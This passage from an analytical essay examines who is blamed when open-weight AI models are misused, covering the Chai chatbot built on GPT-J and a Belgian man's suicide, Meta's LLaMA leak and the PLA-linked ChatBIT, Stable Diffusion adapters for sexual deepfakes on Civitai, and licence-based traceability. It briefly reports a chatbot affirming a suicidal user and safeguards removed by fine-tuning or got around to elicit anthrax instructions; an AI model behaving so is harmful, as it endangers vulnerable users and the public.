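|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and literature | 50.5% | – |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' edits, with unsafe edits removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all users' edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all users' edits, with unsafe replies filtered out | 62.2% | +34.5% |

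Chai could change the safety score by almost 25 points while using the same base model. Adding a filter to the least safe version also increased user retention, which gave Chai a commercial reason to moderate. That reason was limited, because the safest version retained fewer users than either version trained on all the edits.

These scores measure only part of the problem. Lu and colleagues used a moderation tool to decide which training examples were unsafe, and the categories they list cover hate, sexual content and violence, but not self-harm. The classifier that scored the replies detected toxic language, so it would probably have passed a tender message agreeing with a despairing man. A chatbot could therefore have scored well and still treated Pierre much as Eliza did.

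The argument for also blaming EleutherAI is that it released GPT-J with no tendency to steer a suicidal person towards help. The model would continue a despairing conversation as readily as any other text. If EleutherAI had trained it to respond carefully, the chatbot could have behaved as it did only if Chai had weakened that training, on purpose or by accident.

EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, gave a general answer to this kind of criticism in a statement to a US Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. She argued that acceptable use depends on circumstances a model's developer cannot know in advance, and that the developer can help most by giving deployers full information about the model. Her point has some force, since a dark conversation that suits a novel can be dangerous in a companion app. But a developer can foresee that some users will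 be suicidal without knowing which apps people will build.

The practical objection is stronger. The volunteer group that released GPT-J in 2021 had no established method for adding safeguards, since OpenAI's InstructGPT work, which popularised RLHF for language models, did not appear until 2022. Even if the group had found one, Chai's further training might have eroded the safeguards, as fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does.

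EleutherAI could also have kept the weights private. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that safety researchers needed access to such models and that trying to keep them from bad actors was futile, because well-funded organisations could build their own. That argument does not fit Chai, an ordinary start-up that built its product on a free model. Without one, Chai might have paid for access to a closed model, whose owner could have imposed conditions or cut it off after the death. Because EleutherAI published the weights, no owner had that control.

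Chai deserves most of the blame, because it rewarded the chatbot for holding people's attention and could see and change how the chatbot behaved. EleutherAI deserves a smaller share for releasing a model without safeguards for anyone to use. The public blamed EleutherAI for almost none of this, so concern for its reputation gave it little reason to do more than rewrite the model card. A company with a famous consumer brand might have been blamed more.

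## Meta, the LLaMA leak and the Chinese military derivative

Unlike EleutherAI, Meta has a famous consumer brand. It has twice had to answer for what other people did, or might do, with its model weights. In 2023 two US senators criticised it over the leak of its language model LLaMA. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built a derivative called ChatBIT from one of Meta's models.

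### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and, according to CyberScoop, shared the weights only with researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People then shared copies through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta could not stop the spread by asking one site to delete the file.

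Nellis reported for Reuters that Meta would continue releasing its tools to approved researchers. Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said that its approach balanced responsibility with openness.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little it had done to protect the weights (US Senate letter, 2023). They said it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks, and contrasted its sparse documentation with what OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also doubted that "leak" was the right word, because Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the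 company's commercial success.

The senators also complained about the model's behaviour. They said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be somebody's son and asks for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it and also produced answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. Their complaint was about missing safety training, which Meta could have added before release, although anyone with the leaked weights could then have tried to remove it.

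The senators had few examples of actual harm done with LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca, then taken Alpaca down soon after its release. The senators attributed the takedown to incorrect and troubling answers, though the headline of the article they cited also mentions rising costs. Their more serious examples came from other companies' models, including sexual deepfakes made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and malware and fraud produced with ChatGPT. Their warnings about LLaMA itself were mostly about what spammers and criminals might do with it next.

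Alpaca is the clearest example in the letter of a base model's developer being blamed for a derivative. The senators held Alpaca's failings against Meta, even though Stanford had trained the chatbot and taken it down. The leak played no part, because Stanford had obtained LLaMA with Meta's approval. Ten weeks earlier, most reporters covering the Belgian death had treated GPT-J as a technical detail.

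The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had tracked what people did with LLaMA or sent legal takedown notices, and what it had done in training to prevent abuse. They also asked whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model should not be public. Two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' personal data to train AI.

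The two senators also reminded Zuckerberg that his company was under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission. Meta has a lot of business before the US government besides AI, so a hostile letter from senators threatens it in ways it would not threaten a small research group.

### The defence of open release

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter when VentureBeat asked, but told staff at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach".

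Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but he did not consider its release an unacceptable risk because it was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He preferred regulating how people use the technology to restricting who can have it. He also pointed out that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since published a better model, Falcon, so withholding LLaMA would not have made much difference.

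Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together ran a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data, said that spammers had cheaper ways to write spam. He had a commercial interest in open models, but his point is a fair reply to the senators' speculation about spam. It does not apply to their complaint about replies on self-harm.

Manning's argument is stronger, but it holds only if people could have used an equally good model instead. A company that publishes the best open-weight model available cannot make that argument.

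Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, thought the letter was itself a threat, with an unspoken "or else". If he was right, Meta could have reduced the threat by making its models safer or by no longer publishing them. The senators seemed to favour closed models, at least for now. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix faults, but wrote that companies could update and control centralised models more effectively when people abused them.

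### Llama 2

A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report from The Information that Meta was preparing a commercial successor to LLaMA "despite lawmaker inquiries". On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). The company no longer limited the weights to a small group of researchers it had chosen. It published a plain version without safety training and a chat version with it, and the chat version refused enough requests that some users complained.

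Meta therefore addressed the senators' complaint about behaviour but did the opposite of what they wanted on distribution. Only the timing suggests that their letter prompted the safety training. Meta had probably started before the letter arrived, since six weeks is very little time to plan, carry out and test such training. It also had a commercial reason to do the training, because businesses would be reluctant to build products on a chatbot likely to embarrass them. The March leak could have influenced Meta's plans, though the company publicly defended its existing approach at the time.

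The safety training did not end the criticism. At a Senate forum that September, according to people who were there, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his engineers had got Llama 2 to explain how to make anthrax. He and Zuckerberg then had a testy exchange. Meta had spent money on safety and was still blamed when people got around it, so it benefited less than the commercial argument for safety suggests.

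### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024, Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. Two of the six worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The others came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

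*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) concerns intelligence that analysts gather from public sources. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version, on about 100,000 military dialogue records they had collected online. They compared the result, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other developers had also made from LLaMA. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. These gains are small, and the measures track shared words more directly than correct facts.

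Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* credited ChatBIT with about 90% of GPT-4's performance, but that claim was about Vicuna. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because fine-tuning takes relatively little data when the base developer has already trained the model on far more. The dataset's small size therefore shows how much of ChatBIT came from Meta, though it is also a good reason to doubt that the researchers added much military skill.

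Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, took the threat more seriously. He described ChatBIT answering a question about the US Army Research Laboratory accurately where Vicuna answered incorrectly, though the example came from ChatBIT's developers. He also found other projects, so Meta could not plausibly treat ChatBIT as a one-off. Staff at the state aviation company AVIC used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming settings in a simulation, and reported scores 25–31% better. Researchers linked to the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 for simulated combat.

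It is not entirely clear which model ChatBIT was built on. Reuters named Llama 2 but dated it to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA, and the paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B. If it was the original, the researchers started with a model that had no safety training and may have obtained it through the leak.

### Meta's acceptable-use policy

Meta's terms prohibited using its models for military purposes, warfare and espionage. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also called the model "outdated", according to Tom's Hardware.

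The policy let Meta distance itself from the researchers but gave it little power over them, since they had their own copy of the weights. Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers". William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, did not see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar".

More safety training would not have helped much either. A request to summarise public information about an American laboratory is harmless, and a model has no easy way to distinguish a Chinese officer from an American student. In terms of the payoff condition, Meta bore a large share of the blame, but ordinary safety training would barely have reduced the chance of the harm. Keeping the weights private would have done more, though the researchers could then have turned to another open-weight model.

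### Opening Llama to the US military

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed US government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024), Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir were among more than a dozen recipients. This was an exception to the policy Meta had just cited against the Chinese researchers.

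Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that AI would have an open-source standard, and that it would be China's if the United States did not supply one. Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward", since Meta was allowing roughly what the PLA researchers had done without permission.

The Reuters report may have affected when Meta made the announcement, but probably not whether it did. The timing alone suggests that Meta was repairing its reputation, but the company could hardly have arranged access for more than a dozen organisations over a weekend, even though it knew about the story before publication because Reuters had asked it for comment. Its interest in government users was also older. Meta (2024) told the US agency NTIA in March 2024 that federal departments were already building tools on Llama 2. In either case, the decision did not make the weights harder to misuse.

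### Closed and open releases in 2026

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot away from Meta's open-source strategy, during a multibillion-dollar effort to keep pace with rivals. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Llama had received a "middling reaction" from users. Competition explains the change better than ChatBIT does. Zuckerberg also promised new open models on the day Muse Spark launched.

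Meta kept that promise in August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that it trained to learn from Muse Spark. It released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict military use. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier, and announced an independent board structure for model releases. The board is a partial answer to the senators' earlier question about when a model should stay private. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support against Chinese competitors.

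The larger model followed on 15 October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had done additional safety training because open weights carry their own considerations. This is the most direct link Meta has drawn between publishing weights and working on safety, but it did not mention its reputation or any past scandal. In the same announcement, Meta claimed that the safeguards were strong, but not that they would survive fine-tuning, and invited developers to train the model further.

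Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons. "Security" could include fear of another ChatBIT. But Wang also said that he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open. He would have had little reason to volunteer this if he thought the association would badly hurt Meta.

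### What the blame cost

The political damage was visible but limited. Senators from both parties demanded explanations, and ChatBIT became an example in the debate over whether American companies should publish weights at all. But the Pentagon told Reuters that open-source models had both benefits and drawbacks, and within days US defence contractors were using Llama with Meta's approval. By July 2025, RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) treated the case mainly as a gap in international regulation.

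None of Reuters, VentureBeat or Cheung reported that Meta lost customers or revenue over either episode. Meta's shares rose 6% on the day it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, but investors were also reacting to the first product of an expensive overhaul, so the rise does not show that they had been worried about open weights.

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and few people would leave Instagram because of a Chinese intelligence tool. Businesses that built on Llama had little reason to leave because ChatBIT did not make their own products any worse. Researchers could look for a smaller effect by comparing how many new derivatives of Llama and of other companies' models appeared before and after each episode, much as Bachmann and colleagues compared carmakers' sales.

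## Stable Diffusion, Civitai and non-consensual sexual images

Meta's critics worried mainly about possible misuse of its models. The harm done with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text, is better documented and has identifiable victims. People have used modified versions of it to make sexual images of real women and girls without their consent, and journalists, public lawyers and researchers have each blamed someone different. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with the model, once tried leaving sexual material out of a new version, and its experience shows that a developer can lose by making an open-weight model safer.

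### Who made Stable Diffusion

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) credits the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 to CompVis, a university research group in Germany, and the companies Runway and Stability AI. Runway published version 1.5 that October. Stability AI published version 2.0 in November and a larger model, SDXL, in July 2023.

Most people attribute all of these to Stability AI. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) credits it with the whole 1.x series, although Runway published 1.5, which became one of the two most popular versions. Responsibility for a base model can therefore be divided among partners before anyone modifies it, and the best-known partner may be blamed for the others' decisions.

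The developers trained the early versions on LAION-5B, an enormous collection of captioned web images that nobody had curated carefully. Researchers later found that it contained pornography and child sexual abuse images. The first version came with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier meant to block sexual images, but anyone running the model on their own computer could turn the classifier off. Stability AI published no tests of whether people could use the model to make sexual images of real people.

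OpenAI had released its image generator, DALL-E 2, four months earlier. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data, kept the weights private and suspended suspicious users. Researchers found ways around some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

### How hobbyists add a real person's likeness

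At first Stable Diffusion could draw a recognisable face only if the person appeared often in its training data, so people who abused it mostly made images of celebrities. In September 2022 a technique called DreamBooth let users teach a model a new face from three to five photographs. Hobbyists then turned to LoRA adapters, which some makers report training with as few as 20 photographs and a home computer. A private person with a modest social media account now has enough pictures online to become a target.

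Adapters also let people divide the work. One hobbyist makes an adapter for an actress's face and another makes one for a sexual pose. A third person downloads both and combines them with a base model to make sexual images of the actress. The first hobbyist can say the adapter was for fan art, and the second can say it depicts nobody in particular. The base developer can say it supplied neither adapter, though the images are convincing mainly because of its model.

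### What researchers have counted

Most of these adapters were on Civitai, a model hub that opened in November 2022. *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (2024) covers its first year, in which users posted 87,042 models and 2.7 million images. Civitai had flagged 13,516 of the models, or 15.5%, as depicting real people. A looser count, based on the labels attached to models, gave 23.5%.

A year later the number had more than doubled. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 Civitai models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Wagner and Cetinic gathered data on 40.6 million images and 231,252 models and found that about 15% of the adapters, or roughly 33,000, copied a particular person. The two totals are close, though both rely on Civitai's own records.

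Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a rival open-weight generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. The 96% covers only the models the researchers checked by hand, not all 34,439. The people depicted ranged from film stars to an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

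The people who made these models had little to gain or lose commercially, so bad publicity gave them little reason to stop. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" models. Half of those accounts had uploaded only one each, though a single account had uploaded 975. Their tips totaled roughly $1,500.

Civitai also ran a system of "bounties", in which users offered the site's currency to whoever best met their request. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most were for adapters, and the average reward was about $6. In 323 of them, the user wanted the likeness of a real person, who in 289 cases was a woman. Only 24 of these 323 requests were openly sexual.

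These studies measure the supply of and demand for tools, but provide much less evidence of how many abusive images people made. Fewer than 1% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tags "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), although 14.5% carried the tag "sexy". *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* found that users were somewhat less likely to combine real-person models with sexual ones in the pictures they posted. These results offer little reassurance, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so anyone making them had reason to disguise a model's purpose and keep the results off the site.

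Wagner and Cetinic report that the share of new images on Civitai that the site rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. But the category includes revealing clothes and violence as well as pornography, and many of the pictures show fictional characters.

A survey cited by Hawkins and colleagues also suggests that the harm is widespread. In it, 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. Such surveys don't identify which model produced the image.

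### Who took the blame

Journalists concentrated on Civitai. The technology news site 404 Media investigated it in 2023. Its article *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described how users combined models of real people with pornographic ones. 404 Media's reporters had seen the resulting images on Civitai, on Civitai's chat server and elsewhere. Later articles regularly mentioned that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Civitai. The firm had not trained a model or run the site, but readers were more likely to recognise its name than the names of the people uploading adapters.

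Press coverage first had a clear effect on OctoML, which ran the computing service that generated pictures for Civitai's users. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML executives had said some of those pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML ended its business with Civitai, and Civitai added new filters on users' prompts. OctoML could leave quickly because it had other customers, but Civitai depended on the community it would have to police.

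Public lawyers pursued the operators of "undressing" sites, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. These operators are deployers, and many of their services run on derivatives of open-weight models. Kamachee and colleagues cite the firm Graphika, which counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers of such images in September 2023. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024. They were sensible defendants, since they had built a product used mainly for abuse.

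Critics have faulted Stability AI for its choice of training data and its decision to publish the weights. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley mentioned sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion in their 2023 letter to Meta. Kamachee and colleagues make the fullest argument, blaming the surge in sexual deepfakes on a small number of models whose developers trained them on pornography, published the weights and did too little to prevent misuse. They conclude that companies now doing the same with video generators "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm".

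Stella Biderman co-wrote the paper, and her earlier Senate statement defended developers who cannot foresee every use of a model. The two positions are compatible because hardly any legitimate product needs a model that can make fake nude images of real people.

Stability AI's best defence is that it could not have prevented the abuse entirely. Hawkins and colleagues accept that prevention would be difficult for open-model developers because fine-tuning is so effective. Removing nudity from the training data does not stop users from fine-tuning the model to depict a particular person, and a determined user can add nudity the same way. But adding nudity takes more data, time and skill than downloading a model that can already generate it, so filtering would probably deter many casual abusers.

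The chain of derivatives also hides Stability AI's part. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) identified 23,947 models on eight sites whose makers advertised them for uses, mostly sexual, that the main hubs prohibit or restrict. The largest group descends from Illustrious, and another large group from Pony. Both of these models were made from Stability AI's SDXL, but the hubs list them as base models in their own right. A reporter who looks up one of their descendants may never come across Stability AI's name.

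Closed models can be badly abused too, but a company that runs its own generator is easier to blame. In late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of xAI's closed model, Grok, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, at a rate of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Because xAI ran Grok itself, nobody had to work out which company was responsible.

### Why Civitai banned real people

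Civitai's early rules allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual depictions of them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) pointed out that the site still made it easy to combine a model of a real person with one that generated sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues later identified a gap in the wording of the rules, under which Civitai judged an uploader by the example images on the model's page. A model of an actress was therefore acceptable if those images showed her fully dressed.

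Civitai could enforce a strict rule when it wanted to. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them. Its rules on adults were looser, and it applied them unevenly. In August 2024 it banned bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests persisted. The site's standard notice that only "work-safe" images of a real person were allowed appeared on 86% of the ordinary requests for real people but only 58% of the openly sexual ones.

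Two years of bad press had not persuaded Civitai to remove models of real people. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It kept the models of real people, but stopped their makers earning money from them and made them harder to find. Under that pressure, Civitai therefore removed some images of fictional people before it removed models that could make sexual images of real people.

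The concessions did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would have to stop taking card payments on 23 May. According to LA Weekly, the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content in general.

On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, including innocent ones such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. In its *Policy Update* (2025), the company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish that week.

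Civitai also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The American law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. It does not require sites to delete models, including models of real people. The deadline came from the payment companies, though the new laws probably made them more nervous and gave Civitai a respectable explanation for an unpopular decision.

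The press deserves some of the credit. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* had earlier criticised the payment company Stripe for serving Civitai despite its own ban on adult services. Such reporting showed payment companies what they were helping to sell. 404 Media has an interest in claiming influence, and outsiders can't tell how much its articles mattered, but the sequence of events is consistent with the claim.

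The ban led Civitai to delete at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users re-uploaded 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, although its rules prohibited them. Kamachee and colleagues report that some remained there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Other models moved to an archive site that publishes no content rules. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues found 997 models there that were no longer available on Civitai. Across all eight sites, they found 935 models of real people. This is not comparable with the 2024 figure of 34,439, because they searched by keyword and would have missed models whose makers avoided obvious terms. But the gap is large enough to suggest that such models had become much harder to find.

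Civitai later regained ordinary card payments through Stripe for a version of the site called Civitai Green. It credited its moderation system, which it said had become "a competitive advantage, not just a cost center". Civitai has an interest in praising its own moderation, but it did regain card payments. This is the clearest example in the case of safety earning a commercial reward, and the reward went to Civitai while the developers of the models received nothing.

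### Version 2.0 and the users who rejected it

Stability AI had tried a stronger safety measure long before Civitai did. In November 2022, three months after the first release, it published Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering adult images out of the training data. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive, told users that an open model could not safely include both children and sexual material, because a model that can draw each can combine them. He was therefore worried about what people would do with the weights, and chose a measure they could not simply switch off after downloading them.

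Many users were furious. Kamachee and colleagues quote forum posts that call the model "heavily censored" or describe it as abandoned because it could not produce sexual content. Users also complained that version 2.0 was worse at depicting celebrities and copying particular artists' styles. Two weeks later Stability AI published version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult images but kept more of the ordinary pictures of people that the first filter had wrongly discarded.

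Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for derivatives of each generation. They report how many were tagged as not safe for work and the ratio of those to other derivatives. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

| Base model | Derivatives tagged "not safe for work" | Ratio to other derivatives | Other derivatives, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
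| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The researchers see the tiny number for 2.x as evidence that filtering works, though they allow that changes to the model's design and users' preferences may have contributed. The last column supports their caution, because it shows that hobbyists made about 80 times as many ordinary derivatives of 1.x as of 2.x. Most of the fall in sexual derivatives therefore happened because people hardly used 2.x for anything. Filtering is more likely to explain why sexual and other mature models made up about a third of the derivatives of 1.x but about a sixth of those of 2.x.

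The abuse continued because people kept using their copies of the earlier models. In terms of the payoff condition, Stability AI's filter slightly reduced the chance of harm but greatly reduced demand. Hobbyists paid nothing for the weights, but losing them still hurt the company, because a start-up with little revenue needs popularity to attract investors and business customers.

If Stability AI had filtered the first version, users would have had no unfiltered Stable Diffusion to go back to. Some would have waited for another company's model, and others would have worked harder to add sexual content themselves. Still, the same filter would probably have prevented far more harm in August 2022 than it did in November.

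SDXL followed in July 2023 and became popular for sexual content again. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual material. They infer this from how people used SDXL, since the company's technical report does not mention it. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because SDXL was also a better model that attracted more skilled hobbyists, and they could have added the sexual content through fine-tuning, as the makers of Pony and Illustrious did on a large scale. Either way, Stability AI did not repeat the public promise it had made with 2.0 to keep sexual material out of the model.

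### Commitments in 2024 and new terms in 2025

In April 2024 Stability AI and Civitai joined several larger AI companies in adopting principles drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The signatories agreed to keep child sexual abuse images out of their training data and to try to stop people using their models to make more. Civitai later reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such images and was removing five to ten models a month.

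The principles dealt with material that is illegal almost everywhere and that no respectable customer would want. They did not cover sexual images of adult women, who were the subjects of most of the models researchers had counted. Signing them therefore lost Stability AI much less goodwill among its users than releasing version 2.0 had.

A new, broader version of Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 July 2025. It applies to people who run the company's models on their own machines as well as to customers of its hosted services. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) explained that the policy prohibits generating sexually explicit content of any kind, including images of people who don't exist.

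Since 2022, Stability AI had begun seeking business from advertising and entertainment companies, and the advertising group WPP had invested in it that March. Such customers care far more about a supplier's reputation than hobbyists do, which may explain why the company was now willing to anger its old users. Payment companies, new laws and lawsuits against other parties may also have contributed. But changing the terms was much cheaper than filtering had been, because it required no retraining.

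The terms had the most effect on businesses that stood to lose from breaking them, while hobbyists running copies at home faced no comparable pressure. Civitai said it had worked up to the deadline to limit disruption, then removed Stability AI's core models from its own image generator.

The new policy also didn't apply to the models that people had used most. Stability AI and its partners had released the 1.x series and SDXL under earlier open licences, which prohibit unlawful and exploitative uses but don't ban all sexual content. Those two families account for nearly all the derivatives tagged "not safe for work" in Kamachee and colleagues' count.

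## What decides who gets the blame

The original developer can escape blame for a modified model in two ways. Outsiders may never find out which model it was built on, as can happen with descendants of Stability AI's SDXL. Or they may find out immediately and still blame someone else, as they did with GPT-J.

### Licences and labels

Traceability is how easily an outsider can find out which base model a product is built on. A base developer can influence it through the licence, and Meta has asked for more than most. Under its *Llama 3.2 Community License*, a company that offers a product containing Llama must display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. Anyone who uses Llama to make another model and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama" and include a notice file with every copy.

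Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the naming rule and the notice. The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so Meta's name can appear on models that contain none of Meta's weights.

Meta wants to be publicly linked to products built on Llama only when they reflect well on it. It requires the maker of a healthcare assistant to advertise the connection, but its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits people from presenting the output of tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes, such as fraud, as associated with Meta or Llama 4. A fraudster has little reason to obey this rule, and a journalist who finds Llama inside the tool can report the connection anyway.

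Permissive licences require much less. Under the standard MIT licence, people must keep the copyright notice in any copies they pass on. A company that runs the model on its own servers doesn't give its users a copy, so it doesn't have to show them the notice. Apache 2.0, the licence Meta chose for Muse Glimmer, has no rule about product names either.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, took a middle course. Its *Modified MIT License* requires a product to display "Kimi K2" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 in July 2026, requiring a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year. Moonshot could write safety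 conditions into such an agreement, although the revenue threshold suggests that it mainly wants a share of the money.

A developer that requires derivatives to carry a label raises its own share of the blame in the payoff condition, because the label makes their connection to the developer easy to find. It also gets more of the credit when a derivative succeeds. If it came to expect more blame than credit, it could drop the requirement from its next licence.

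### Two disputed base models

Deployers have their own reasons to hide a base model. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company whose coding tool has more than a million daily users, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn intercepted the tool's requests within hours and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and quickly blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

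According to The Decoder, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have named Kimi in its announcement and promised to correct this with the next model. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes how Cursor trained it further on code. VentureBeat suspects that Cursor kept quiet because investors valued it at nearly $30 billion as a research company, and because some customers worry about Chinese suppliers. Cursor confirmed neither motive, but both are plausible and would apply to other companies that build on Chinese models.

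In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor had authorised access through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Nobody reported any harm, so the episode is evidence about traceability and only indirectly about blame. If Composer 2 had damaged a customer's software before its Kimi base was discovered, the customer could have blamed only Cursor. After the discovery, the two companies could have argued over whose fault it was, since Cursor said that only about a quarter of the model's computing effort went into the Kimi base.

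The Japanese company Rakuten faced a similar dispute over its open-weight model, Rakuten AI 3.0. In the model's description on Hugging Face, Rakuten credited "the best from the open-source community" without naming a base model. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that developers had found DeepSeek V3 named in the configuration file, which tells software how to run the model. The technology site KOCPC reported that the model's dimensions matched DeepSeek's exactly, and described a controversy over the removal of DeepSeek's licence file.

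Neither site is a strong source, but the public configuration file shows that the two models have the same design. This is good evidence of a shared origin but not proof, because Rakuten could in principle have trained new weights in DeepSeek's design, at enormous expense.

Rakuten published its model files, so anyone could inspect them. Cursor ran its model on a hosted service, and according to VentureBeat, outsiders learned which model it was built on only because the company forgot to disguise a name. Companies with hosted products can easily avoid that mistake, and the original developer can expect little blame for harms done by products that never reveal its model.

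### The problem of many hands

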